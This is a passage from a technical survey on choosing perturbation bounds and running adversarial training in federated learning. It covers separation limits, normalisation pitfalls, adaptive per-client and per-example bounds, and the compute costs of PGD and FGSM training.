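The researchers then tested the images made at 0.4 on a model that was mathematically guaranteed to give the original label for 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the automatic images, the model matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but for many images the answer it guarantees is wrong.

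Smaller bounds had a similar effect. On images perturbed within a bound of 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. The sample was only about 20 images, but the pattern held across a range of training bounds, and even models trained with bounds below 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended ones. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it.

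MNIST was the only dataset on which models were robust enough to show the effect clearly, but Tramèr and colleagues expected it to appear on others as training improved. They pointed to earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. Even the customary bound may not be entirely safe. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the CIFAR-10 attack images that their best model misclassified, and people misclassified many of them too. They concluded that attacks bounded only by a norm produce some invalid images, which no model should be expected to classify.

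Large bounds also make training harder. They increase client drift and can cause single-step training to fail.

### The separation limit

Some values of ε are impossible for any classifier, however good the training. Suppose two examples x and x′ belong to different classes and lie no more than 2ε apart. Their midpoint is

$$m = \frac{x+x'}{2}, \qquad \|m-x\| = \|m-x'\| = \frac{\|x-x'\|}{2} \le \varepsilon$$

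Suppose x and x′ are examples from different classes and their midpoint m is within ε of both. A classifier that is correct and robust at both examples would have to assign m to both classes, which is impossible. Perfect robust accuracy on a dataset therefore requires ε to be less than half the distance between the closest pair of examples from different classes.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured that distance in the ℓ∞ norm on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. Each value in the third column is half the value in the second.

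| Dataset | Closest pair in training set | Limit on ε | Common ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) | 0.005 |

All the common bounds are below the limit. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are far enough apart, a classifier with perfect accuracy and robustness exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If every member of the other classes is more than 2ε from x, then a change of at most ε leaves the input within ε of x and more than ε from every member of the other classes.

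Applying this rule requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, but a real model is trained on only a sample. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network in their experiments had 43.5% robust accuracy on test images, 50 points below its robust accuracy on training images. The obstacle was generalisation, not the separation limit. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise.

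A bound above the limit can still work. The certified MNIST model reached 87% certified accuracy at 0.4, above the limit of 0.369, because the minimum separation may involve only a few unusual pairs. SVHN's separation was originally zero because one photograph appeared twice with different labels, and Yang and colleagues removed three examples to get 0.094. An ε below the limit can also be too large. People relabelled 21% of the automatically generated digits at 0.3, although the closest pair in MNIST would allow 0.369. The limit misses these cases because MNIST doesn't include the ambiguous digits that exist between two classes.

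### The same ε in different units

Most image pipelines normalise their inputs before training, subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ. The mean cancels out when comparing two images, but the division rescales every change:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{pixel}}}{\sigma}$$

With σ = 0.25, a bound of 8/255 in pixels becomes 0.125 in normalised units. If the server sends out 0.125 as the training bound and each client normalises its own data, a client that divides by 0.10 trains at 3.2/255 in pixels, while one that divides by 0.5 trains at 16/255. Their bounds differ by a factor of five even though the configuration file has only one ε. The opposite mistake is to apply 8/255 directly to normalised data, which gives 2/255 in pixels when σ is 0.25 and less than a single brightness level when it is 0.10.

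In a central pipeline, somebody would probably notice a wrong σ by looking at a few perturbed images. Kairouz and colleagues warn that a federated server cannot directly detect errors in how clients prepare their features, such as inverted pixels, and a wrong σ is an error of this kind. Accuracy on clean images may not reveal it either, because a client that trains with too small a bound will tend to score higher on them.

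Differences in image resolution cause a related problem. Kairouz and colleagues mention clients with low-resolution cameras whose images are then scaled up. Repeating pixels to double an image's width and height also doubles the ℓ2 size of any perturbation in it and quadruples the ℓ1 size, but leaves the ℓ∞ size unchanged.

*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids the normalisation problem by putting normalisation inside the classifier and stating every bound for raw images with values from 0 to 1. A federated server can do the same by sending fixed values of μ and σ as part of the model, so that clients perturb the raw image. The clients must still agree on the raw scale, because an ε of 0.031 barely changes pixels that run from 0 to 255.

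### Why one bound may not suit every client

Even with identical preprocessing, a single ε can be too large for one client and too small for another. Suppose two clients photograph the same kinds of object, one in good light and the other in dim light that shrinks all differences between pixels to a fifth. If the closest pair of images from different classes is 0.20 apart on the first client, the equivalent pair is 0.04 apart on the second. The limits are half these distances, 0.10 and 0.02. A bound of 8/255, or 0.031, is less than a third of the first client's limit but exceeds the second's. If attackers can change pixels by 0.06, the first client needs a larger bound, while the second cannot be fully robust even at 8/255.

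The right bound also depends on where the attacker acts. Someone who alters the image file can change a dim photograph as much as a bright one. If the attacker instead puts a sticker on the object, the camera records it under the same dim light, which shrinks the sticker's effect along with the rest of the image's contrast. A bound that scales with each client's contrast makes sense for that attacker, so dividing by the client's own σ could be a deliberate choice.

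Benchmarks show a milder version of the same mismatch. Xiong and colleagues use a bound of 8/255 on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. That bound is about 30% of the limit on CIFAR-10 and 67% on SVHN, based on measurements by Yang and colleagues. Each experiment uses only one dataset, so no single model is trained on both.

Label skew can hide contradictory training examples until the server averages the clients' models. When Tramèr and colleagues altered a 1, they always turned it towards a 7 or a 4, the digits they found most convincing as targets. Suppose one client holds only 1s and another only 7s, and some 1 lies within 2ε of some 7. Adversarial training can then produce an image near the midpoint labelled 1 on the first client and nearly the same image labelled 7 on the second. Each client can fit its own data perfectly, so neither can detect the contradiction.

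Clients also cannot find a safe bound by measuring their own data. The closest pair of examples from different classes on one client is at least as far apart as the closest such pair in the whole federation, so a local measurement tends to suggest too large an ε. A client with only one class has no such pair to measure.

Experiments show uneven results between clients. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) reports that, with non-IID data, averaging adversarially trained models widens the accuracy gap compared with ordinary training. It attributes this to class imbalance, which carries over into the adversarial examples, so the result isn't direct evidence that a shared ε causes the gap. Separating the two causes would require varying ε by client while holding the class mix fixed.

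## Choosing the bound without inspecting the data

No published experiment appears to have chosen the input bound for a federated model from private client data and then shown that the choice was good. Researchers have developed most of the methods this would need, usually for other purposes. These include ways to see roughly what private data look like, to collect statistics about the data, and to change a bound during training, and they differ greatly in what they require clients to do.

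| Procedure | What clients send besides model updates | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis and public data | Nothing | None on clients |
| Synthetic examples | Updates to a second model | 1,000 rounds in the published demonstration |
| Private statistics | One number per client per round | Tens of short rounds without training |
| Per-example bounds | Nothing | More attack steps or more passes |
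| Adjustment by the server | Clean and robust accuracy | A validation attack in every round |
| Search over candidates | An accuracy for each candidate | Up to one full run per candidate |
| Perturbation generators | Nothing | A second, small model on every client |

### Start from the threat and test on public data

An engineer can set ε without touching client data by working out what an attacker could change:

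1. Decide where the attacker acts (on the image file, say, or on the object in front of the camera) and choose a norm that fits.
2. State the largest plausible change in the units of the raw input, and convert it with the preprocessing constants that the server sends out.
3. Apply changes of that size to public examples of the same kind and ask people to label the results. If they often give a new label, lower the bound.
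4. Train models on the public data at several bounds, and attack all of them at the bound from step 3.

If a thermometer has a range of 125 °C and an attacker can shift its readings by half a degree, the bound is 0.5/125, or 0.004. That is about an eighth of 8/255, the usual bound for photographs.

Step 4 goes wrong if the engineer attacks each model at its own training bound and keeps the one with the highest robust accuracy. Let A(θ, ε) be the robust accuracy of a model with weights θ at bound ε. A larger ε-ball contains every change that a smaller one does, so no model can do better against the larger one, and neither can the best model:

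$$\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \max_\theta A(\theta,\varepsilon_2) \le \max_\theta A(\theta,\varepsilon_1)$$

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. A search that maximises robust accuracy over ε will therefore tend to select the smallest candidate, whatever the data.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, trained CIFAR-10 models at several ℓ∞ bounds and attacked each model at eight bounds, four of which are in the table. For the model in the last row, the training bound rose steadily from zero over the first 50 epochs.

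| Training bound | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| 24/255, raised gradually | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |

The best training bound depends on how much the attacker can change pixels. If the attacker can change them by 16/255, the model trained at that bound beats the one trained at 8/255 by ten points. If the attacker is limited to 8/255, the two are practically tied on robustness, and the model trained at 8/255 is better because its clean accuracy is 16 points higher. Scoring the first three models at their own training bounds gives 46.47%, 22.73% and 9.69%, which makes 8/255 look clearly best whatever the attacker's limit.

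The run in the third row failed, since its accuracy of about 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes. The fourth row shows that training can succeed at the same bound if ε is raised gradually. A federated server can do this by sending out a slightly larger ε each round, which requires no extra work from clients. But a phone that takes part once, early in the run, contributes only weakly perturbed examples.

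Setting the bound moderately too high may reduce robust accuracy only slightly. In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models with bounds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and tested all three at 0.01. Robust accuracy was 69.79%, 69.06% and 66.04%, so training at three times the attacker's bound lowered it by less than four points.

The procedure reveals nothing about clients and takes no training rounds, but it depends on the public data resembling theirs. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) mention tuning on a public proxy as an option in some cases in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, if the proxy is similar enough. An engineer can't easily check the similarity without seeing the client data. For example, well-lit public photographs would make a bound of 8/255 look safe even if half the clients worked in dim rooms.

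### Look at synthetic examples

The server can also train a generator that produces artificial examples resembling the clients' data. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* as a substitute for looking at real examples when debugging. For images they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Only the discriminator needs real data, so clients train it and send back updates, and the server trains the generator against it.

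A generator can memorise and reproduce somebody's private images, so they trained it with differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a procedure releases. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in whether they include one user's data, and any set of outcomes S,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon_p}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

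The privacy parameter is written ε_p here because its usual symbol, ε, already denotes the perturbation bound. Smaller values of ε_p mean stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. In federated training, the system clips each user's update to limit its size and adds random noise to the sum of the updates. The generator receives information about users only through the discriminator, so the same guarantee covers it. The server can then inspect any number of synthetic images without weakening that guarantee.

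The demonstration simulated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. A software bug had inverted the pixels on half the phones, and the classifier's accuracy had fallen sharply on them. Augenstein and colleagues trained one GAN on users with high accuracy and another on users with low accuracy, each for 1,000 rounds with ten users per round. The synthetic characters were crude, but comparing the two sets made the inversion obvious. Such a bug is realistic, since the handwriting dataset they used stores pixel intensities with the opposite sign to a common copy of MNIST.

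The simulation gave no useful privacy, with ε_p at about ten million, because only 3,400 users were available. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that ε_p would be 2.38 and 1.48 for the two GANs with a population of two million and 1,000 users per round. At 2.38, including a person's data can make any outcome at most about 11 times as likely, apart from δ. They did not run a system of that size, which would need a million device turns to train one generator.

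They did not use the method to choose a perturbation bound. An engineer could do so by training a generator on preprocessed client images, perturbing its output at several bounds, and asking people to label the results. Crude images would probably show the pixel range and contrast well enough for the engineer to catch a bound that is wrong by a factor of five because of normalisation.

Finding the point at which a 1 becomes a 7 requires much better images. A blurred 1 that resembles a 7 will change class under a small perturbation, so the estimated safe bound will be too small. GANs can also suffer from mode collapse, where they produce only a few kinds of image, and if the ambiguous kinds are missing, the estimate will be too large. Retraining to get a better generator uses up more of the privacy budget, and Augenstein and colleagues list training with minimal tuning among the things such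 models still need.

### Collect a private statistic

Clients can measure something about their own data and report only a number. A useful model for this comes from clipping, where the server has to choose a threshold C for the size of updates without knowing how large they are. Andrew and colleagues let C follow a chosen quantile. Each client sends one bit saying whether its update was within C. The server averages the bits, adds noise, and applies

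$$C \leftarrow C\cdot\exp\left(-\eta\,(b-\gamma)\right)$$

where b is the noisy share of updates within C, γ is the target share and η sets the speed. If too many updates fit, C falls, and if too few fit, it rises. It settles where b equals γ. Because each step multiplies C, a starting value that is wrong by a factor of ten does little harm. With η = 0.2 and the median as the target, a tenfold rise takes about 25 rounds. On five of six federated tasks, clipping at the median worked as well as the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. The extra privacy cost was tiny. With 100 clients per round, the updates needed about 0.5% more noise for the same guarantee.

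The same rule can be adapted to the perturbation bound. The version below is an illustration that no published work appears to have tested.

1. The server sends the current ε to a sample of clients.
2. Each client finds, for every example, the nearest example of another class in its own data, and halves the distance.
3. It reports the share of its examples whose half-distance is at most ε.
4. The server averages these shares with noise to get b, and updates the bound:

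$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon\cdot\exp\left(-\eta\,(b-\gamma)\right)$$

Suppose ε is 16/255, b is 0.25, the target share γ is 0.05 and η is 0.5. The exponent is −0.5 × (0.25 − 0.05) = −0.1, and e^(−0.1) is about 0.905, so the new bound is 16/255 × 0.905, or about 14.5/255. The server repeats this with new clients until ε settles.

The distances don't depend on the model, so the server can finish choosing ε before training begins. It should start with a high ε, because a low target makes the bound fall much faster than it can rise. The bound can rise by at most 2.5% per round, so doubling it takes at least 28 rounds, but halving it can take as few as two. For clipping, Andrew and colleagues recommend starting low, because a high clipping threshold adds a lot of noise to the model early on.

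Noise matters more at a low target than at the median. The default noise gives b a standard deviation of 0.05, which is as large as the target share in the example. But an error of that size moves ε by only 2.5%, and errors in different rounds partly cancel. Sampling more clients also helps, because the same total noise is spread over more reports.

The more serious problem is that half-distances don't show whether people can still recognise a changed image. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes put the separation limit at about 27/255. At an ε of 16/255, b would be zero, so the rule would raise the bound past 27/255, although people already misread CIFAR-10 images changed by 25/255. The rule can therefore give only an upper limit. It is useful if that limit is below the bound from the threat analysis, which would mean that some classes are too close together for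 that bound. The rule is also more robust than measuring the closest pair, because a few mislabelled duplicates at distance zero barely affect a 5% quantile.

Even the ceiling is likely to be too high under label skew, because distances measured within one client overestimate those across the whole federation, which makes b too low. A client with only one class raises ε if it reports zero, and if it reports nothing, the result covers only the clients with several classes. Clients could instead measure distances to a shared set of public images, but the procedure would then depend on a proxy again.

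Newer work on private thresholds still deals with clipping rather than how far to perturb an input. *PAC-DP* (2026) personalises the clipping threshold and criticises earlier adaptive methods for lacking a principled link between the threshold and the privacy budget. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) varies the threshold by round and by network layer. On a regression task, it reached the target score with ε_p at about 0.1, while a fixed threshold reached the same score at 0.4.

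### Let each device set a bound for each example

Some images lie close to another class and others lie far from every other class, so any single ε is a compromise. Three methods developed on pooled data adjust ε for each training example. In a federated system, they would reveal no additional information about the data, since the bounds can stay on the device.

MMA training, a method from Ding and colleagues, estimates the margin, which is the smallest change to an input that makes the current model misclassify it. PGD first finds a harmful direction, and a bisection search then looks along that direction for the point where the model's prediction changes. If the margin is below a cap, the model trains on the image at that point. Misclassified images stay unperturbed, and correctly classified ones also contribute a clean loss.

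With the cap at 32/255, the CIFAR-10 model reached 84.36% clean accuracy, 47.18% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 18.91% at 16/255. Its accuracy is close to that of the model trained at 8/255 on both clean images and weak attacks, and higher on strong attacks. The cap also needs much less careful tuning than a fixed bound. Lowering it from 32/255 to 12/255 reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 by less than four points, whereas ordinary PGD training worked at 16/255 but failed at 24/255. But TRADES, a method that uses a fixed bound and a different loss, did better at 8/255, with 52.92%.

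Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store a bound for each image and update it once per epoch. They first attack the image at a slightly larger bound. If the model still classifies it correctly, they set a target one fixed step above the stored bound. Otherwise they attack at the stored bound, which becomes the target if the model classifies the image correctly. If the model fails again, the target is one step below the stored bound. The stored bound then moves a tenth of the way to the target. Training starts with a warm-up at a bound of 8/255, because an untrained model fails under every attack, which would drive all the bounds towards zero.

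On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, clean accuracy rose from 83.20% to 87.26%, while robust accuracy under 1,000-step PGD fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. The average bound settled around 11/255. Images that got small bounds often looked ambiguous to people, which suggests that the bounds reflected a real property of the images. On ImageNet, the trade was less favourable against strong attacks. A ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71%, but its accuracy at 16/255 fell from 35.82% to 22.72%.

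Cheng and colleagues' customised adversarial training starts every image with a perturbation bound of zero. Each time training reaches an image, the method attacks it at the stored bound plus 0.005 and keeps the increase only if the attack fails. As the bound grows, the method shifts more of the label's weight to a random distribution over all the classes. A Wide ResNet trained this way had 93.48% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.38% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

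That robust figure needs caution because it is close to the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached under AutoAttack four years later, with far more data and computation. The same model's accuracy also fell to 61.88% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, so testing with cross-entropy PGD clearly overstated its robustness. A version trained with a mixed loss kept 71.67% under that attack. In a separate test on a smaller network, per-example bounds and softened labels improved robustness substantially only when used together.

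Few passes would severely limit two of these methods. The bound of Balaji and colleagues changes by at most 0.19/255 per visit, because the step is 1.9/255 and only a tenth of the movement is kept. It hardly moves in two visits, and the warm-up alone lasts five to ten epochs. Customised training needs at least seven visits to reach its cap of 8/255, so an image seen twice would face attacks of at most 1.3/255 on the first visit and 2.6/255 on the second. MMA training depends less on earlier visits because it searches for the margin afresh each time, but the search requires extra computation on the device.

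Label skew may cause a different failure, because a client that holds only one class can train its local copy to predict that class for every input. Attacks on the copy then fail, and the stored bounds rise although the model has learned nothing useful about other classes. More generally, all three methods measure what the current model resists, not whether a person would still give the image its original label, so MMA and customised training still need a sensible cap. The original experiments on these methods used only pooled data.

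### Adjust the bound from reported accuracy

The server could adjust the bound during training according to how accuracy changes. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does something similar inside the network. To save memory, clients train a large model as a chain of modules, one after another. The first module receives images, and each later one receives features, the numbers that the previous module outputs. Adversarial training of a later module needs a bound on changes to those features, and nobody can set that bound by looking at the features.

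When module m−1 is finished, clients attack its input and report the largest resulting change in its output, Δz. The server averages these and sets the feature bound for the next module at round t to

$$\varepsilon^{(t)}_{m-1} = \alpha^{(t)}_{m-1}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max \|\Delta z_{m-1}\|\right]$$

It then adjusts the multiplier α from validation results. Let C and A be the current clean and adversarial accuracy, and C\* and A\* the final values for the previous module. The server

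- raises α by 0.1 if C/A is more than 1.05 × C\*/A\*;
- lowers α by 0.1 if C/A is less than 0.95 × C\*/A\*;
- otherwise leaves it alone.

If the previous module finished with 80% clean and 60% adversarial accuracy, the ratio was 1.33, and the server leaves α unchanged while the new ratio is between about 1.27 and 1.40. At 78% and 52% the ratio is 1.5, so the server treats the model as too weak under attack and raises the bound. Tang and colleagues found that starting α at a small value, such as 0.3, made training more stable.

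The ablation switched the adjustment off. Robust accuracy means accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation bound of 8/255. In the runs marked "weaker devices", more clients had little memory and slow processors.

| Setting | Clean, with | Clean, without | Robust, with | Robust, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.79% | 79.04% | 59.22% | 56.98% |
| CIFAR-10, weaker devices | 76.47% | 77.02% | 59.51% | 58.01% |
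| Caltech-256 | 45.04% | 59.99% | 19.74% | 10.80% |
| Caltech-256, weaker devices | 43.39% | 53.64% | 14.93% | 8.06% |

The adjustment trades clean accuracy for robustness. The trade was good on CIFAR-10, but on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, clean accuracy fell by 15 points while robust accuracy rose by 9. Whether that is an improvement depends on the application. When Tang and colleagues stopped giving extra modules to stronger devices, the adjustment made almost no difference to robustness on CIFAR-10.

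None of this sets the input bound, which stays at 8/255 throughout. The rule also wouldn't work if an engineer simply applied it to that bound. If the server measures adversarial accuracy A at the current training bound and the ratio is too high, the rule raises ε, which strengthens the attack, lowers A and raises the ratio again. The bound could keep growing until training failed. Measuring A at a fixed attack bound avoids this loop, because a larger training bound would then usually raise A and lower C. But the engineer has to choose that attack bound first, so the rule can only fine-tune training against a threat already defined.

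The first module has no predecessor to supply a target ratio, so the engineer would have to choose one for the input. Clients would also have to hold back some data for validation and attack it every round. The accuracies they report can reveal something about their data unless the server collects them privately.

### Search over candidate bounds

A more direct approach is to treat ε as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, and try several values. The server trains one model per value, asks clients to attack each model at the same fixed bound, and keeps the one with the best balance of clean and robust accuracy. Clients reveal little, but each value requires a separate training run, so the search quickly uses up their passes.

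The FE-MNIST run by Zizzo and colleagues made about 2.1 passes per image over 2,500 rounds. Trying five bounds at that length would take 12,500 rounds and nearly 11 passes per image. If the engineer had only 2.1 passes and used half of them for the search, each trial would get about a fifth of a pass.

Short trials are also likely to favour small bounds. Training at a large ε takes longer to start making progress, and in the experiments of Ding and colleagues it failed altogether at 24/255 without a gradual start. A search that drops the weakest candidates early may therefore reject a bound that would have performed best in a full run.

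The server can instead give different clients different candidates within one run, and gradually favour the candidates that do well. FedEx, which Khodak and colleagues introduced in 2021, tunes the settings of local training this way. This takes fewer rounds, but values of ε are harder to compare. All the clients contribute to one averaged model, so a client that trains at 4/255 benefits from robustness that other clients learned at 16/255.

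Choosing between candidates also requires precise measurements. Suppose 100 clients report robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 20 points across clients. The standard error is then 2 points for the average, and about 2.8 points for the difference between two candidates measured on separate groups of that size. This is much larger than the 0.4-point difference in the CIFAR-10 table above between the models trained at 8/255 and 16/255, under an attack of 8/255. Testing both models on the same clients would remove much of the client-to-client variation from the comparison.

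Privacy noise also makes the search harder. If the server added the default noise of Andrew and colleagues to the reported accuracies of 100 clients, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 10,000 clients and the same total noise, this falls to 0.05 points. Andrew and colleagues also warn that tuning may itself weaken privacy, and that the final model's privacy guarantee has to account for this. For phones, then, it makes most sense to search on public data. A few hospitals that can make hundreds of passes could run the search on their own data.

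### Learn a perturbation generator on each client

Adversarial training can also replace PGD with a small network that learns to produce harmful changes. Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization*, give every client its own. In a Stackelberg problem, a leader commits to a choice and followers respond to it. The shared model x is the leader, and the clients' generators y₁ to yₙ are the followers:

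$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{y_i \in \mathcal{Y}_i} f_i(x, y_i)$$

Each client adjusts the model to lower its loss and adjusts its generator to raise it, then projects the generator's parameters back into an allowed set 𝒴ᵢ. The server averages only the models. The generators stay on their clients, so they add no communication.

The experiment used Banking-77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank, limited to its 20 most frequent classes. Ten clients with very different mixes of classes trained the language model BERT for 100 rounds, and all ten took part in every round. Each generator turned random noise into a perturbation of the word embeddings. The results below were measured on unmodified text, with standard deviations in brackets.

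| Training | Worst client | Mean over clients |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 34.09% (0.00) | 55.56% (1.02) |
| One shared generator | 34.09% (1.61) | 55.60% (0.89) |
| A generator per client | 38.18% (1.90) | 54.50% (0.33) |

Personal generators raised accuracy on the worst client by four points and lowered mean accuracy by about one point. This is mildly encouraging for fairness between clients, but it does not measure adversarial robustness, because Yashwanth and colleagues did not attack the models in this comparison. They report a larger gain on coloured handwritten digits, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 52.23% to 72.37%. In that experiment, the inner problem reweights groups of examples and does not perturb the images.

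The method personalises the form of the perturbation, but it also requires someone to choose the size of the allowed set 𝒴ᵢ within which each generator searches. A limit on the generator's parameters is harder to interpret than a limit on pixel changes.

It is also a poor match for phones. The analysis covers only full participation, and Yashwanth and colleagues warn that a client returning after many rounds would have a generator fitted to an old model. That mismatch may break the convergence argument. Their improved algorithm removes a persistent error in the inner search but requires an extra gradient evaluation at every step.

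### Evidence for different bounds on different clients

There is very little direct evidence on setting ε by client. The closest experiment is in *RobQFL* (2025), which studies quantum federated learning, where clients train models built from quantum circuits. It used 15 clients and compared five schedules. Two gave every client the same bound, either 0.1 or 0.3. The other three assigned bounds to successive clients in a repeating cycle: 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 in the weak cycle; 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 in the moderate cycle; and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the strong cycle.

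The best schedule depended on what share of clients did adversarial training. When half or fewer did, a fixed bound of about 0.1 was the most dependable. At around three-quarters, the moderate cycle matched the fixed bound's clean accuracy and was more robust to attacks at about 0.1. When every client took part, the strong cycle gave the most robustness but modestly reduced clean accuracy. When most but not all clients took part, very large bounds reduced robustness to moderate attacks.

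These results suggest that averaging can combine models trained at different bounds without ruining them. They don't show that a client benefits from a bound suited to its own data, because *RobQFL* assigned bounds by a client's place in the cycle. Testing for that benefit would require setting each client's bound according to its contrast, sensor or class separation. It would also require a common attack bound for comparing clients, since a client could otherwise appear more robust by choosing a smaller ε.

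## Local adversarial training with few passes over the data

The bound ε limits how far a client may change an image, but the client must still choose how carefully to search for a harmful change and how often to update the model. A phone that trains only twice in a whole run can search carefully for one harmful change per image and update the model once, or it can search roughly and update the model several times. This choice affects how robust the model becomes and how much battery the phone uses.

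### The cost of one update

The work in each update can be measured in forward-backward computations, in which the client runs a batch through the network to get the loss, then works back through the layers to get gradients. An ordinary update takes one. Each PGD step adds another, since the attack needs a new gradient each time the image changes. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with a K-step attack takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. If the client perturbs only a share q of each batch, this factor falls to 1 + qK.

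In the table, each time the client loads a batch counts as one visit. Batch replay, explained below, updates the model several times per visit.

| Method | Updates per visit | Computations per update | Computations per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PGD-10 on half of each batch | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| PGD-7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Batch replay, eight repeats | 8 | 1 | 8 |

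Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of nine times for a ten-step attack is probably lower because the attack steps need gradients only for the pixels, not the weights.

A phone can also go through its data more than once in a round. Suppose it has time for eight gradient computations per image. It could make one update per batch with PGD-7, run four local epochs with FGSM, or replay each batch eight times. The last two options give the model more updates but also move it further from the other clients' models before the server averages them. Choosing the number of local epochs involves the same trade-off.

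### How many visits each method needs

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained the same network on pooled CIFAR-10 data with three adversarial training methods, varied the number of epochs, and found the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy at 8/255. The test attack used 50 steps and ten random restarts. The update counts below are calculated from their batch size of 128.

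| Method | Visits to each image | Updates | Computations per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | about 3,900 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Batch replay, eight repeats | 10 | about 31,300 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with a random start | 15 | about 5,900 | 30 | 6.3 |

The measured times closely match the computation counts. An epoch of PGD-7 took 8.0 times as long as a single replay of the dataset, and an epoch of FGSM took 1.9 times as long.

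PGD and replay are better choices when visits are limited, and FGSM is better when computation is. A hospital that can join only ten rounds but has a good graphics card should probably use PGD. In longer runs by Wong and colleagues, PGD also reached the highest robust accuracy, at 50.69% after 40 epochs, compared with 46.06% for FGSM after 30 and 46.18% for replay after the equivalent of 12.

Ten visits to each example is far fewer than adversarial training usually uses. The code of Mądry and colleagues made about 205 passes over the data to reach a similar robust accuracy with a larger network. Much of the reduction came from the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Wong and colleagues raised it steadily from zero to a peak in the first half of training, then lowered it back to zero in the second. An engineer who wants to reduce the number of visits should therefore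 try adjusting the learning rate before changing the attack.

In a federated run, the server could send out the learning rate each round so that its rise and fall span the whole run. But a phone whose only turn came in the first or last tenth of the run would train at less than a fifth of the peak rate, so its images would have little influence on the model. These differences in influence even out over ten visits per image, but not with a single visit.

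Shortening the PGD attack saves computation but makes the trained model less robust. When Shafahi and colleagues increased the attack from two steps to seven on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 17.08% to 22.76%, but clean accuracy fell from 67.94% to 59.87% and training took two and a half times as long.

### Single-step training with a random start

Mądry and colleagues had found that FGSM training gave no robustness against PGD at large bounds. Wong and colleagues made it work with a small change:

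1. Change every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the changed image, and move every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any value that is now more than ε from the original to that limit.
4. Update the weights on the result.

The starting point and the step size both matter a lot. These CIFAR-10 models all trained for 30 epochs at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

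| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation left from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that exist, as it did in ℓ2 attacks on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues. To rule this out as the explanation for the successful models' results, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks small enough for a solver to compute their exact robustness at a bound of 0.1. The FGSM network was robust on 96.8% of test images and the PGD network on 96.7%.

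The method also works on larger images. On ImageNet, 15 epochs took 12 hours on one machine with four consumer graphics cards and gave 43.43% robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of 2/255.

### Catastrophic overfitting

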